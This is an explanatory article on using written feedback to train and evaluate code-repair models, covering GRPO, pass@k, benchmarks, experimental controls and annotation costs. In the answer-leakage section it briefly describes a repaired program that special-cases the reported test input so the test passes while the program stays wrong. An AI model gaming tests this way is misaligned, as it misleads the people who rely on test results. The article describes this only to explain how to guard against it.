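# Natural-language feedback for training code generation and program repair models

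## What written feedback on code is

Natural-language feedback on code is text that explains what is wrong with a program and, often, how to fix it. A person can write it, as in a code review, or a language model can. Researchers use it to help models repair failed programs and to train models to fail less often. Programming suits this research because running tests on the resulting program shows whether the feedback helped, without relying on opinions about how good it sounded.

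Chen, Scheurer and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Code Generation by Training with Natural Language Feedback*, give a small example. The task, from a collection of beginners' exercises in Python, asks for a function that adds up the three lowest positive numbers in a list. A model wrote this:

```python
def sum_three_smallest_nums(lst):
    lst.sort()
    return sum(lst[:3])
```

The program sorts the list and adds the first three entries. The task description included one test, a list of seven positive numbers whose three lowest are 7, 10 and 20, and the program correctly returns 37. It gives the wrong answer when a zero or a negative number is among the three lowest. For the list −5, 0, 4, 6, 9, it returns −1 instead of 19.

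A human annotator wrote that the code sums the three smallest numbers when it should sum the three smallest positive ones, and that it "needs to disregard negatives and 0". The repaired program has one new line at the top, `lst = [x for x in lst if x > 0]`, which removes zeros and negative numbers before sorting.

### Four signals from one failure

The easiest information for a model to get from this failure is a single bit indicating that the program did not pass. Once somebody has written the tests, obtaining the bit takes only a little computing time. It doesn't indicate which line is at fault or whether the program was nearly right.

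Running the program also yields execution output with almost no extra work, here a message that a test expected 19 and got −1. A crash often produces something more specific. *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which the output includes the type of error (a division by zero), the line where it happened and the last input. Even so, execution output describes a symptom. No line of the summing program crashes, so the model has to work back from −1 to the missing condition. It can easily infer the wrong one, because a program that sorted the list and then skipped the first two entries would also return 19.

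Written feedback explains why the code fails. In the comment, the annotator traces the wrong total to the word "positive" in the task, which the code doesn't account for, and describes the change needed. The comment applies to every list, including lists that no test contains. Human-written feedback is expensive, however. Chen and colleagues paid annotators an average of $23 per example, and each example took 27 minutes on average, though these figures cover both writing the feedback and repairing the code by hand. A model can write feedback far more cheaply, but it may be wrong.

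A full corrected program gives the model a complete solution to the task, but it doesn't explain the correction or show which part of the code matters. Chen and colleagues suggest that writing feedback is often less work than writing the repair, since a repairer may also have to restructure code, read documentation and test the result. Their method assumes this, and they did not time the two jobs separately. The assumption seems doubtful for the summing program, where the repair is shorter than the explanation, and more plausible for a large codebase.

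Terms vary between papers. Hübotter and colleagues count error messages and failing tests as feedback, and Chen and colleagues call a repaired program a refinement. It is still useful to distinguish execution output from feedback, because a computer produces execution output automatically, whereas feedback requires a diagnosis.

### Where the feedback goes

The most direct way to use feedback is to put it in the prompt, the text a model receives before it writes. The model gets the task, the failing program and the feedback, and produces a repaired program.

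Feedback can also be used to make training examples. A model uses the comments to write repairs, and the researchers keep the repairs that pass the tests. They then train on each task paired with its repaired program, leaving out the comments. Chen and colleagues call their version imitation learning from language feedback. The feedback can instead serve directly as a training signal, as in self-distillation, where a model learns to predict without the feedback what it predicts with the feedback in its prompt.

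*The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (Tayal, Sharma and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the wider field, sorts methods by how long the feedback's effect lasts. Its example is a coding agent, a model that works through a task in many steps with access to tools. To fix a bug, the agent runs the tests, reads the error messages and revises its patch. The messages guide the current attempt but leave the model unchanged for the next one. If the developers later train the model on the successful and failed attempts, the same messages also affect how it handles later tasks.

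Let θ be the model's weights, the adjustable numbers that determine its output. Given only a task x, the model produces a program y with probability π_θ(y | x). Given also the failing program y₀ and the feedback f, the probability becomes π_θ(y | x, y₀, f), which is ideally higher for a correct y. Putting feedback in the prompt does not change θ, so the model's chances are the same as before when it is next given only a task. Nobody can give feedback on a program before it exists. A better first attempt without feedback therefore requires different weights, and only the two training uses change them.

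Some systems store old feedback and put it into later prompts. This can help with a new task, but the model then sees feedback before its first attempt. Tayal and colleagues also note that mistakes in the stored feedback spread to later work.

### How training changes a model

A language model writes one token at a time, where a token is a word, part of a word or a symbol. At each step it assigns a probability to every possible next token. Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on a new set of examples, usually a small one. It adjusts the model's weights so that the target text of each example, such as the repaired summing program, becomes more probable given its task.

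Reinforcement learning needs no target text. The model being trained, called the policy, writes a program. A computer runs the tests and returns a reward of 1 for a pass or 0 for a failure. An update to the weights then makes the tokens of successful programs more probable and those of failed programs less probable.

The update needs a standard of comparison, since a pass on an easy task deserves less weight than a pass on a hard one. An older method, PPO, trains a second model, typically about as large as the policy, to estimate how much reward to expect. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a paper on mathematical reasoning, introduced a cheaper alternative called Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO. The policy makes several attempts at the same task, and the average reward of the group becomes the standard. In its simplest form, attempt i receives the advantage

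$$A_i = r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)$$

where r_i is its reward and G the number of attempts. (The original version also divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards.) Suppose the policy writes four programs for the summing task and one passes. The mean reward is 0.25, so the passing program gets an advantage of 0.75 and each of the others gets −0.25.

Two weaknesses follow from the formula. Every token in a program receives the same advantage, so the update lowers the probability of every line in the failing program, including the sorting line that also appears in the correct repair. And if all four programs fail, every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from the group. Hübotter and colleagues attribute both weaknesses to the reward, which reduces everything that happened in an attempt to one number. They argue for training on text because an error message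 is available at the same moment as the reward and contains more information.

Training methods also need a way to measure how far apart two sets of predictions are. The usual choice is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence:

$$\mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_i p(i)\,\log\frac{p(i)}{q(i)}$$

Here p(i) and q(i) are the probabilities that the two distributions give to outcome i. Suppose a model has just written `lst` at the start of the function body. An equals sign would lead to the filtering line, and a full stop to the sorting line. Without feedback the model gives these tokens probabilities of 0.1 and 0.9, and with feedback 0.5 and 0.5. The divergence of the first pair from the second is 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.5) + 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.5), or about 0.37. Identical predictions would give zero. Swapping p and q gives 0.51, so the divergence is not an ordinary distance, and the order a method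 uses affects the result.

KL divergence has two uses in this field. GRPO, as *DeepSeekMath* defines it, uses a KL penalty to keep the policy from drifting far from a reference model while training it to increase reward. Self-distillation trains the model to reduce the divergence itself, with the predictions made after seeing the feedback as the target.

### Measuring success

The standard score for code models is pass@k, the probability that at least one of k sampled programs passes all the tests. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, estimate it by generating n programs for each task, where n is at least k, and counting the number c that pass:

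$$\text{pass@}k = \mathbb{E}_{\text{tasks}}\left[1 - \frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}\right]$$

The fraction is the share of all possible selections of k programs that contain only failures, and 𝔼 is the average over tasks. If a task has five programs and two are correct, the score for k = 1 is 1 − 3/5 = 0.4. For k = 2, three of the ten possible pairs contain only failures, so the score is 1 − 3/10 = 0.7. Estimating the k = 2 score from the single-attempt rate of 0.4, as 1 − 0.6² = 0.64, gives too low a result here because it allows the same failing program to be chosen twice. The 2021 paper shows that this shortcut is biased in general.

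In the same paper, Codex, an early OpenAI code model, solved 28.8% of problems with one sample and 70.2% with a hundred. A repair is a second attempt, and second attempts sometimes succeed without any feedback, so a repair that passes is weak evidence that the feedback helped.

Five collections of tasks supply most of the numbers in this literature:

- MBPP (2021) contains 974 short Python exercises for entry-level programmers, including the summing task, each with three tests. Chen, Scheurer and colleagues put one test in the task description and kept the others hidden for scoring.
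- HumanEval (2021), released with Codex, contains 164 hand-written Python problems with an average of 7.7 tests each.
- APPS, from *Measuring Coding Challenge Competence With APPS* (2021), contains 10,000 problems from coding websites, from introductory to competition level, half of them for training.
- LiveCodeBench, by Jain, Han and colleagues (2024), in *LiveCodeBench*, collects dated problems from programming contests, so that evaluators can restrict a test to problems newer than the model's training data. It includes a repair task in which the model receives an error message or a failing test.
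- *SWE-bench* (2023) contains 2,294 real issues from 12 Python projects on the code-hosting site GitHub, each of which requires a change to an existing codebase.

These tests are now largely too easy for the leading models, so a high score no longer separates one frontier model from another. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review published in August, reports that these models score at least 95% on both HumanEval and MBPP and attributes most of the remaining error to faults in the datasets. On SWE-bench, the best model at launch in 2023 solved 1.96% of the issues. *Beyond Passing Tests* (Kadam, 2026) reports that the top score on SWE-bench Verified, a subset of 500 problems checked by software engineers, was 97.00% on September 1, 2026. An old benchmark can still be useful for comparing the same small model with and without feedback.

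Tests can also be wrong. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 problems that one of the company's models had often failed. Reviewers found serious faults in the tests or problem descriptions of 59.4% of them. In one case, the tests import a function called `get_annotation`, which the issue never mentions, so a correct fix that uses another name fails. The audit also found that every frontier model it tested could reproduce some of the original fixes or problem texts from memory. These faults matter for research on feedback because faulty tests mark good repairs as failures, and a model that has memorized a fix has little need for feedback.

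### The dialogue experiments of 2021

Correcting a code model in words goes back at least to the paper in which Austin and colleagues at Google introduced MBPP. They scored models on single attempts and also studied whether a model could hold a dialogue about code. The model wrote a program, a person responded in ordinary language, and the model used the response to improve the program. Human feedback halved the error rate compared with the model's first attempts.

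That was a striking result for models of the time, although the extra attempts may account for some of the halving. The paper also reported that, without dialogue, the largest models solved 59.6% of MBPP problems when the prompt contained a few worked examples, and that fine-tuning on a separate part of the dataset added about 10 percentage points at most model sizes. Dialogue left the model's weights unchanged, so a person had to give feedback on each task, whereas the gain from fine-tuning lasted. In 2023, Chen, Scheurer and colleagues asked people to comment on a model's failures during training so that nobody would have to do so afterwards.

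## Testing whether feedback makes code more correct

A model that passes more tests after feedback has not necessarily benefited from it. Verma (2026) shows this in *Try Again, Don't Look Back* with Qwen2.5-Coder, a family of small code models. The smallest model tested, with 1.5 billion parameters, solved 56.6% of the tasks in an extended version of MBPP on its first attempt. Verma then allowed up to eight retries on each failed task, each time showing the model its failed program and the test output, and the share of solved tasks rose to 68.8%. When Verma instead gave the model only the original task again, with no mention of the failure, eight retries raised the share to 74.9%.

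Verma's model read execution output, but claims about written feedback face the same difficulty. A repair may pass because the model had another try, because the error message was enough without a diagnosis, because any extra text would have changed what the model wrote, or because the feedback contained the answer. Even when feedback helps, using the same budget for fresh attempts might help more. Each possibility needs its own control, a comparison that changes only the suspected cause.

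### Second attempts and error messages

The simplest control is to show the model its failing program and ask for a correction without saying what is wrong. *FeedbackEval* (2025), a benchmark for code repair, reports that models repaired an average of 53.1% of programs in a single attempt with minimal feedback. *Revisiting Feedback-Driven LLM Code Repair* (2026), a replication study, describes the benchmark's simplest feedback as a generic repair request. If a detailed diagnosis raised the rate to 60%, the detail would account for only about seven percentage points. The 53.1% figure may be lower for other collections of bugs. Some of the benchmark's bugs are artificial, created by fixed rules or by GPT-4o-mini, and a bug planted in otherwise sound code may be easier to fix than a model's own mistake.

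Whoever writes the feedback has usually seen the execution output, so a fair test gives the repair model that same output in both conditions and adds the written diagnosis in only one. Verma tested four retry prompts, including two that allow this comparison. The table shows the percentage of 378 tasks solved after up to eight retries, for three model sizes.

| Prompt for each retry | 1.5 billion | 3 billion | 7 billion |
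|---|---|---|---|
| No retry | 56.6 | 59.8 | 70.9 |
| Original task only | 74.9 | 77.8 | 82.0 |
| Failed program and a notice that it is wrong | 68.8 | 70.9 | 80.2 |
| Failed program and execution output | 68.8 | 73.5 | 81.0 |
| The same, with an instruction to diagnose the failure in words first | 68.8 | 74.3 | 82.8 |

Writing a diagnosis first made no difference for the smallest model. It added 0.8 points for the middle one and 1.8 points, or about seven tasks, for the largest, and more than doubled the number of tokens the models wrote. Execution output did not significantly outperform the bare notice at any model size. However, these models diagnosed their own failures, and a small model that cannot write the program may also be unable to explain the bug. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about feedback from a person or a stronger model.

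### Shuffled feedback

A comment might help merely because adding any text to a prompt can change the model's output. The shuffled-feedback control tests this by giving each program a comment written for another program. The shuffled and unshuffled conditions use the same set of comments, so the overall length and style of the comments stay the same.

Before any training, Chen and colleagues compared repairs made with the right human feedback to repairs made with unrelated feedback, on tasks that their model, CodeGen-Mono 6.1B, had failed in all 30 attempts. With the right feedback, pass@10 was 13.8% and pass@1 was 2.0%. With unrelated feedback, they were 4.0% and 0.4%. The researchers ran this control because a model may already be able to repair some programs without help, or may ignore the feedback and solve the task in a completely different way. In either case the repair passes, so the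 pass rate alone would overstate how much the feedback helped.

The gap between 13.8% and 4.0% is good evidence that the content of the feedback mattered, but its size is harder to interpret because feedback on the wrong program can mislead the model. For example, a model told about a missing base case in a recursive function may add one to a program that has no recursion. The gap could therefore combine the benefit of correct advice with the harm of irrelevant advice. Testing the model with a neutral request for a repair would help separate the two.

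Gehring, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *RLEF*, ran a similar test with execution output. They had used reinforcement learning to train Llama 3.1 models to solve programming contest problems over several attempts, giving them test results after each failed attempt. For the control, they replaced the real results with those of a faulty solution to a different problem. The models then repaired far fewer errors. Their pass@1 also fell, and the drop was larger when the models had more attempts per conversation.

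Pass@10 fell only slightly when the models received random output. With ten conversations per problem, a model can score well by trying varied programs and ignoring the messages, and Gehring and colleagues concluded that their models did roughly this. An evaluation that reported only pass@10 would have missed most of the effect, so it makes sense to run the random-output control at the number of attempts users will make.

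A newer experiment, *Falsification, Not Exposure* (İşcan, 2026), controls more of the prompt. It tested three models with 0.5 to 1.5 billion parameters on 290 cases, each pairing a model with a task on which eight earlier attempts had all failed. The models made four new attempts per case under each prompt condition. One prompt contained the failed program and up to six failed tests with their expected results. The control prompt kept the program and instructions but replaced the test results with an equal number of generic reminders to meet the requirements. The models solved 26 cases with the test results and 11 with the reminders.

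This disagrees with Verma, who found no detectable benefit from the content of execution output. One possible reason is that Verma retried every failed task, including those the model would probably have solved on the next attempt, whereas İşcan kept only persistent failures. The disagreement may also be partly due to chance, since İşcan's effect reversed in a separate sample of 60 cases.

### The resampling baseline

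Even if the content of the feedback matters, repair may do no better than the resampling baseline, which uses the same budget for fresh attempts. In *Is Self-Repair a Silver Bullet for Code Generation?*, Olausson, Inala and colleagues (2023) worked out how to make this comparison for self-repair, in which a model repairs its own programs using its own feedback.

"Is Self-Repair a Silver Bullet for Code Generation?" divides self-repair into four stages. The model first writes n_p independent programs for a task. A computer runs each one and collects an error message or a failing test. If none passes, the model explains what is wrong with each program, then writes repairs based on the explanations. When one model does both jobs, it can write the explanation and the repair in a single response, and it writes n_fr such responses for each failing program.

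The result is a repair tree. The task is the root, the first programs branch from it, and the explanations and repairs branch from the programs. The number of programs in a full tree is

$$k = n_p + n_p \cdot n_{fr}$$

and the fair comparison is with pass@k for the same model without repair. A tree that begins with five programs and gives each of them three repairs contains 5 + 5 × 3 = 20 programs, so it has to beat pass@20. Comparing it with pass@1, or even pass@5, would favour repair.

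Olausson and colleagues tested the March 2023 version of GPT-4 on 300 APPS problems, comparing repair with an equal total number of fresh attempts. With 10 first attempts and one repair of each, or 20 programs in total, the pass rate was 1.05 times that of 20 fresh attempts. For example, if fresh attempts solved 60% of the problems, this ratio would mean that repair solved 63%. With 2 first attempts and 10 repairs of each, or 22 programs in total, the pass rate was 0.97 times that of 22 fresh attempts.

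A simplified calculation shows why it matters how samples are divided between first attempts and repairs. Suppose that every first attempt at a problem fails, but each has a 30% chance of being close to a correct solution. A repair of a close attempt passes half the time, and a repair of any other attempt never passes. With 10 first attempts and one repair each, every attempt has a 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15 chance of leading to a correct program, so the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.85¹⁰, or about 80%. With only 2 first attempts, the chance that at least one is close is 1 − 0.7² = 51%. More repairs cannot raise the success rate above 51%, because only close attempts can be repaired.

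When the number of repairs per program was fixed, generating more first attempts consistently improved self-repair relative to the baseline. Making more repairs to the same programs helped little, and often lowered the relative pass rate at small budgets. The researchers think this is because a varied set of first attempts is more likely to include one that is close to correct. If a model chooses the wrong algorithm for a contest problem, it may spend ten repairs adjusting the details, while a new attempt might use a different algorithm.

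It was also hard to predict where repair would beat a fresh attempt. Stronger models repaired more programs on easier tasks, but a fresh attempt at those tasks was also more likely to pass. GPT-4's best result on APPS was a relative gain of about 8%, and GPT-3.5 gained only marginally, with the largest numbers of first attempts. Gains were larger on hard problems, reaching 34% for GPT-3.5 at competition level. Feedback quality also mattered, since weaker models beat the baseline at every budget when a stronger model wrote the explanations.

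Counting programs leaves out the explanations, so Olausson and colleagues repeated the analysis with a budget measured in tokens, including those in the feedback. The main trends remained, though repair was somewhat less useful when they simulated a user who works on one program for a while before starting again. Neither the program count nor the token count includes the text a model reads, which also costs money. In İşcan's experiment, prompts with a failed program were more than three times as long as prompts with only the task. When a person writes the feedback, a token count leaves out most of the cost, and money or working hours would be a better measure.

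### Equal budgets on later models

Olausson and colleagues studied models from 2023. Later results suggest that whether feedback makes code more correct depends on how capable the model is and whether its training included repair.

Gehring and colleagues compared three independent attempts with up to three successive ones, in which the model saw the test results after each failure. Before they trained it, Llama 3.1 70B solved 26.2% of the test problems with independent attempts and 27.4% with successive ones. GPT-4o solved 25.3% with independent attempts and 24.3% with successive ones. After training on conversations that included execution output, the Llama model solved 30.3% with independent attempts and 40.1% with successive ones, so repair had become much more effective than resampling for the same number of programs.

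The smaller 8B model reached 16.0% with successive attempts after the full training, but only 10.9% when the researchers withheld test results during training and asked it to try again. Practice at making several attempts was therefore not enough to produce the gain. The original models often returned the same program despite an error message, while the trained ones made larger changes.

Without such training, small models still do better with fresh attempts. In Verma's table, fresh attempts beat every prompt that contains the failed program at 1.5 and 3 billion parameters, although their lead over the written diagnosis at 3 billion could be due to chance. At 7 billion, the methods are statistically tied. Verma attributes the worse results to anchoring, the tendency to make small edits to a bad program instead of reconsidering it. When the prompt included the failed program, 33% to 68% of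 retries were nearly identical to the previous attempt, compared with 2% to 14% of fresh attempts.

Two further checks support this explanation. Adding solutions to other tasks had no significant effect, so a longer prompt was probably not the cause. Verma also found the penalty in DeepSeek-Coder, a separate model family. The model with the weakest first attempts lost the most, 13.8 points, when it saw its failed program and a bare notice, while the model with the strongest first attempts lost the least, 1.9 points. This trend suggests that stronger models are hurt less by seeing their mistakes, but six configurations are too few to establish a general rule.

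In İşcan's results, test feedback improved repair but was no better than resampling. Attempts given only the failed program solved 8 of the 290 cases, and adding the test results raised that to 26. Fresh attempts also solved 26. Showing a small model its own bad code made it less likely to succeed, and the test results only offset that loss.

In *How Many Tries Does It Take?*, Arimbur (2026) tested larger and newer models, including Llama 4, Qwen3 32B and Gemini 2.5. Up to four rounds of repair with error messages improved all seven models, by 4.9 to 17.1 points on HumanEval and by 16.0 to 30.0 points on a cleaned subset of MBPP. These gains are relative to a single attempt, so they do not show that repair is better than resampling. In a direct comparison of four models on HumanEval, repair matched or beat resampling for all except the 8B model.

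This is some evidence that repair now compares more favourably than it did, but the comparison was loosely controlled. The two methods used different temperatures, a setting that controls how random a model's output is, and the tests that supplied the error messages also determined the scores. HumanEval is also now too easy to show much difference between methods. The 2023 finding thus still holds for small models without special training, but appears weaker for more capable ones. None of these experiments includes a frontier model released in 2026, so a claim that feedback saves money on such a model would need a new comparison.

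### Answer leakage

Feedback can also succeed by containing the solution, a problem called answer leakage. For the program that sums the three smallest positive numbers, a reviewer might write "add `lst = [x for x in lst if x > 0]` before the sort". A model can copy that line without understanding the bug. None of the comparisons so far would reveal this. Shuffled feedback makes leakage harder to notice, because a solution to the wrong task is useless, so the gap between matched and shuffled feedback becomes very large.

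Whether leakage matters depends on the purpose of the feedback. If researchers only want correct programs to train on, a repair copied from the feedback is still correct. But such feedback amounts to a full solution, so the effort of writing it should be compared with the effort of writing one. Leakage is a more serious problem when researchers claim that a person or model can diagnose bugs, particularly if the feedback writer had access to the reference solution. *FeedbackEval* ranks feedback from a model with access to the correct answer among the most reliable kinds it tested, but this result doesn't show how well the same model would do on a new problem with no known answer.

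One check is to count how often the feedback includes code. Olausson and colleagues did this after finding that GPT-4 repaired more programs with human explanations than with its own. Only 2 of the 80 human explanations contained a block of Python or pseudocode, and GPT-4's explanations contained none by design, so copied code is unlikely to explain the difference. The check is imperfect because a precise sentence can also reveal the answer, as with a one-line bug, where a good diagnosis may be almost the same as the solution.

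Another approach limits how much a hint may reveal. *Benchmarking Code Improvement with Progressive, Adaptive, and Interactive Feedback* (2026) compared controlled hints with unrestricted ones on eight models. The unrestricted hints often led to more repairs in fewer turns. With controlled hints, the repair rate varied less from run to run (an average standard deviation of 0.24, versus 1.10 with unrestricted hints). The higher repair rates are consistent with leakage but don't prove it, because the controlled setting also determined which failing test each hint addressed.

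Execution output can also leak answers. If a message shows that the list −5, 0, 4, 6, 9 should give 19, a program can check for that list and return 19, which passes the reported test but leaves the program wrong for other lists. Gehring and colleagues guarded against this during training by taking error messages from public tests and basing the reward on both public and private tests. Verma's messages came from the tests used for scoring, but any leakage would have helped the methods that lost to resampling.

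### Testing an explanation on a weaker model

Most of these controls evaluate a whole method, but a developer may also want to know whether a particular explanation is good before showing it to somebody. In *Automating Human Tutor-Style Programming Feedback*, Phung, Pădurean and colleagues (2023) tested explanations on a simulated student, a weaker model that tries to fix the bug with and without the explanation.

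In their system, GPT-4 acts as the tutor. It receives a learner's failing program, a failing test and, where possible, a corrected program, and it writes a detailed explanation and a one-sentence hint. GPT-3.5 then tries to repair the program ten times without the explanation and ten times with it. Let n₁ be the number of correct programs without the explanation and n₂ the number with it. The system accepts the hint if

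$$n_2 \ge n_1 \quad\text{and}\quad \left(n_2 \ge 5 \ \text{ or } \ n_2 \ge n_1 + 2.5\right)$$

The explanation must not make results worse, and it must either lead to a correct program at least half the time or produce at least three more correct programs. If the hint fails this test, the system starts again, making up to three attempts in total. If they all fail, it leaves the learner to a human tutor.

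One learner had written a palindrome checker that reversed a list in place and then compared it with itself, so it accepted every word. GPT-3.5 fixed the program twice without the explanation and six times with it, so the system accepted the hint. For a program that merged two strings, GPT-4 wrote three wrong explanations. GPT-3.5 fixed that program eight, six and five times without them and never with them, so the system rejected all three.

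Human evaluators judged about 95% of the accepted hints to be good, compared with about 92% of those from human tutors. The system withheld hints for 12.5% to 26.7% of the programs, depending on the dataset. Much of the quality came from giving GPT-4 the failing test and the corrected program. Testing on the simulated student added 2 to 13 points. The evaluation was small, with 79 programs and two evaluators. The evaluators had also written the human hints, but neither rated their own.

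The method needs a weak student, because a repair is informative about an explanation only if the student would probably have failed without the explanation. When GPT-4 was the student, the share of good hints on basic algorithms fell from 94.7% to 84.8%, because GPT-4 tended to fix the program even when the explanation was wrong. Dropping the comparison with n₁ also lowered the share, to 86.8%.

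The comparison was not perfectly controlled, because the prompt with the explanation also told GPT-3.5 to stop if the explanation seemed incorrect or confusing. Some failures may therefore be refusals. Leakage is also a risk, since an explanation that contains the whole fix would easily pass. Phung and colleagues reduced this risk by showing learners only the short hint, and their evaluators checked that the hint left some of the work to the learner. Leakage is a problem for training as well, because some researchers now use successful repairs as a reward for feedback models.

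### Weak tests

All of these measurements assume that a program is correct if it passes its tests. Chen and colleagues put one of MBPP's three tests in the prompt, which left only two to judge each repair. The summing program passed the visible test even though it was faulty.

EvalPlus (2023) adds many more tests to HumanEval and MBPP, with a median of 105 additional tests per task for MBPP. İşcan used the original tests to decide whether an attempt looked successful and the additional ones, up to 300 per task, to decide whether it counted as a success. With fresh attempts, the models passed the original tests in 42 cases but passed both sets in only 26, so more than a third of the apparent successes were wrong.

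The stronger tests also changed the comparison between methods. Resampling passed the original tests in 42 cases, while prompting with the failed program and its test results passed in 35. With the additional tests, both methods passed in 26. Weak tests can therefore change which method appears better, and the error does not always favour feedback. When researchers select repairs for training, weak tests also let some wrong programs into the training data as correct examples.

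Even a large test suite covers only a limited set of inputs, and it usually doesn't measure whether code is secure or easy to maintain. Passing the tests also doesn't show that the model followed the feedback, so the comparisons below are needed even with better tests.

| Comparison | Explanation it can rule out | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Feedback against a generic request to repair the same program | Any second attempt would have worked | *FeedbackEval* |
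| Execution output with a written diagnosis against execution output alone | The error message was enough | Verma |
| The right feedback against feedback on another program | Any text of this kind would have helped | Chen and colleagues |
| Repairs against an equal budget of fresh attempts | Resampling would have done as well | Olausson and colleagues |
| Feedback with and without solution code | The repair copied the answer | Olausson and colleagues, who counted explanations containing code |
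| A weaker model's repairs with and without the explanation | The repair model could have fixed the bug unaided | Phung and colleagues |
| Scores on visible tests against scores on additional hidden tests | The repair works only for the tests the model has seen | İşcan |

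## Collecting feedback from people

Researchers can pay people to write feedback on a model's programs, or they can reuse comments that developers wrote in the course of their work. Paid annotators comment on exactly the failures the researchers want to fix, but each comment takes minutes to write. A large company already has millions of developer comments. Developers didn't write them to train models, though, and picking out the usable ones takes considerable work.

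### Paying annotators

Chen and colleagues hired annotators through Surge AI, a data-labelling company. The annotators worked on the 321 MBPP tasks that the researchers' model had failed in every attempt. For each task, an annotator saw up to 10 failing programs and had three things to do:

1. Choose a program that looks easy to correct, or skip the task if every program would need extensive changes.
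2. Write one to four sentences that describe what is wrong and how to fix it. The sentences may name variables and functions but may not include whole lines of code.
3. Copy the program and make the fewest edits that let it pass all the tests.

The instructions illustrate the second step with a program that should return the largest items in a list but calls `heappop`, which returns the smallest. Good feedback points out this mistake and recommends the function `nlargest`. The instructions reject one comment that recommends `nlargest` without mentioning the mistake and another that supplies a corrected line of code. Banning code limits how much of the answer the feedback reveals, although naming `nlargest` reveals most of it here.

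The researchers then applied three filters. The repaired program had to pass every test. The researchers also read the feedback to confirm that it was correct, since an annotator might fix a program properly but explain it badly. Finally, the edit distance between the two programs (the number of characters to insert, delete or replace) had to be less than half the length of the longer one. The repair of the summing program qualifies because it adds a line of 36 characters, counting spaces and the line break, and the repaired program has 108, so the distance is 33% of that length.

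This process yielded 195 triples, each containing a failing program, its feedback and its repair, covering about 61% of the 321 tasks. The selection favours small bugs. A program built on the wrong algorithm would probably drop out at the first step, because it isn't easy to correct, or at the last filter, because its repair is nearly a new program. The collection therefore provides little evidence about feedback on larger mistakes.

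Feedback averaged $23 and 27 minutes per sample, but the times varied widely. A tenth of the samples took 4 minutes or less, and another tenth took 43 minutes or more. The cost per training example is also higher than $23, because some comments never lead to a correct repair. Chen and colleagues used annotations on 44 tasks to train a repair model, then gave this model human feedback on 128 other tasks. It repaired 78 of them, and those repaired programs became the final training set. Feedback on all 172 tasks at $23 each comes to $3,956, or about $51 and one hour of work per final example.

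The paper counts only 122 pieces of feedback, which would lower the figure to $36. That count excludes the 50 comments that produced no correct repair, but annotators had to write those before anyone could know they would fail.

The $51 may overstate the cost because it includes human-written repairs, which the method needs only for the first 44 tasks. If the $23 were split evenly between feedback and repair, for example, the cost without repairs would be about $32. The true cost would be higher, however, if annotators were also paid for work that the filters removed. At $51 each, 10,000 examples would cost about half a million dollars. Part of that expense recurs, because Chen and colleagues expect a new combination of model and task to need new feedback.

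### Correcting database queries in words

People who can't read code can also give useful feedback if something first explains the code to them. *Speak to your Parser* (Elgohary, Hosseini and Awadallah, 2020) tried this with SQL, the standard language for querying databases. In one example, a user asks for all locations whose names contain the word "film". A model turns the question into a query that finds the right locations but returns their addresses. The system uses a template to describe the query in plain English, and the user replies: "Address is wrong. I want the name of the locations."

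The SPLASH dataset contains 9,314 pairs of a question and feedback, each with the wrong query and a correct one. The researchers collected realistic mistakes by running an existing query-writing model on Spider, a public collection of questions about 200 databases, and keeping the queries it got wrong. Ten annotators with no knowledge of SQL reviewed 5,409 queries, at an average of six minutes each. They read the question, the explanation and a few rows of the database, then decided whether the query was right. If it was wrong, they wrote at most 15 tokens of feedback. The limit encouraged them to describe the change instead of answering the question again. The researchers paid by the hour to reward quality over speed, and checked samples of everyone's work. A second group of annotators then paraphrased each comment, which roughly doubled the dataset.

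The annotators were good at judging whether queries were correct. When the researchers mixed in 427 correct queries, the annotators recognized 96.4% of them. They also approved 279 queries that differed from the reference answer, and a manual check found that 95.5% of these were correct. One such query expressed the same price range differently.

They found it harder to describe errors. In a sample of 200 comments, 81.5% fully described the correction, 13.5% described part of it and 5% only reworded the question. Most of the incomplete comments concerned queries with large errors. *Learning to Simulate Natural Language Feedback for Interactive Semantic Parsing* (2023), which reused the dataset, reports that the feedback was typically inaccurate when a query lacked an entire subquery (a query nested inside another) or contained a wrong one. The study excluded 805 such examples. One of the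 comments reads only "don't repeat". The 15-token limit may be part of the cause, since a missing subquery is hard to describe in so few words.

Elgohary and colleagues used SPLASH to train repair models, not to improve the model that wrote the original queries. Their best repair model corrected 25.16% of the wrong queries in the test set. With shuffled feedback it corrected only 5.6%, so the content of the feedback mattered.

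*NL-EDIT* (Elgohary, Meek and colleagues, 2021) raised the correction rate to 41.17%. Its model translates a comment into a list of edits, such as removing one search condition, and a program applies them to the query. The training data also included 50,000 synthetic examples, made at almost no cost. For each one, a program takes a correct query, breaks it with up to four random edits and fills in a template that describes how to undo them. Without this extra data, the model corrected 35.01% of the queries. A version that never saw feedback still corrected 19.81%, because it had learned some of the query-writing model's systematic mistakes.

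The value of this feedback fell as query-writing models improved. The researchers trained their repair model on the mistakes of one query-writing model, then tested it with newly collected feedback on the mistakes of three better ones. Feedback raised overall accuracy by 20.3 points for the original model but by only 4.3 points for the strongest. The gain shrank partly because a better model leaves fewer wrong queries to fix. The share of wrong queries that the repair model could correct also fell, from 41.1% to 21.3%. The researchers suspect that the remaining errors are in complex queries, where it is harder to find the part a comment refers to. A collection of human feedback may therefore lose value as models improve, even if all its comments are accurate.

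### Code review comments

Software teams write feedback on code every day in code reviews. A colleague comments on particular lines of a proposed change, and the author revises the code in response. The original lines, the comment and the revised lines form the same kind of triple that Chen and colleagues paid for.

Li, Duan and colleagues (2022), in *Automating Code Review Activities by Large-Scale Pre-training*, gathered such triples from popular GitHub projects in nine programming languages. GitHub doesn't record which comment led to which revision, so if a later update changed the lines a reviewer had commented on, they assumed the comment had helped cause the change. They dropped cases in which one comment matched several revisions or several comments matched one revision. This left about 150,000 training examples, more than 750 times as many as Chen and colleagues had. They used these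 to train a model called CodeReviewer.

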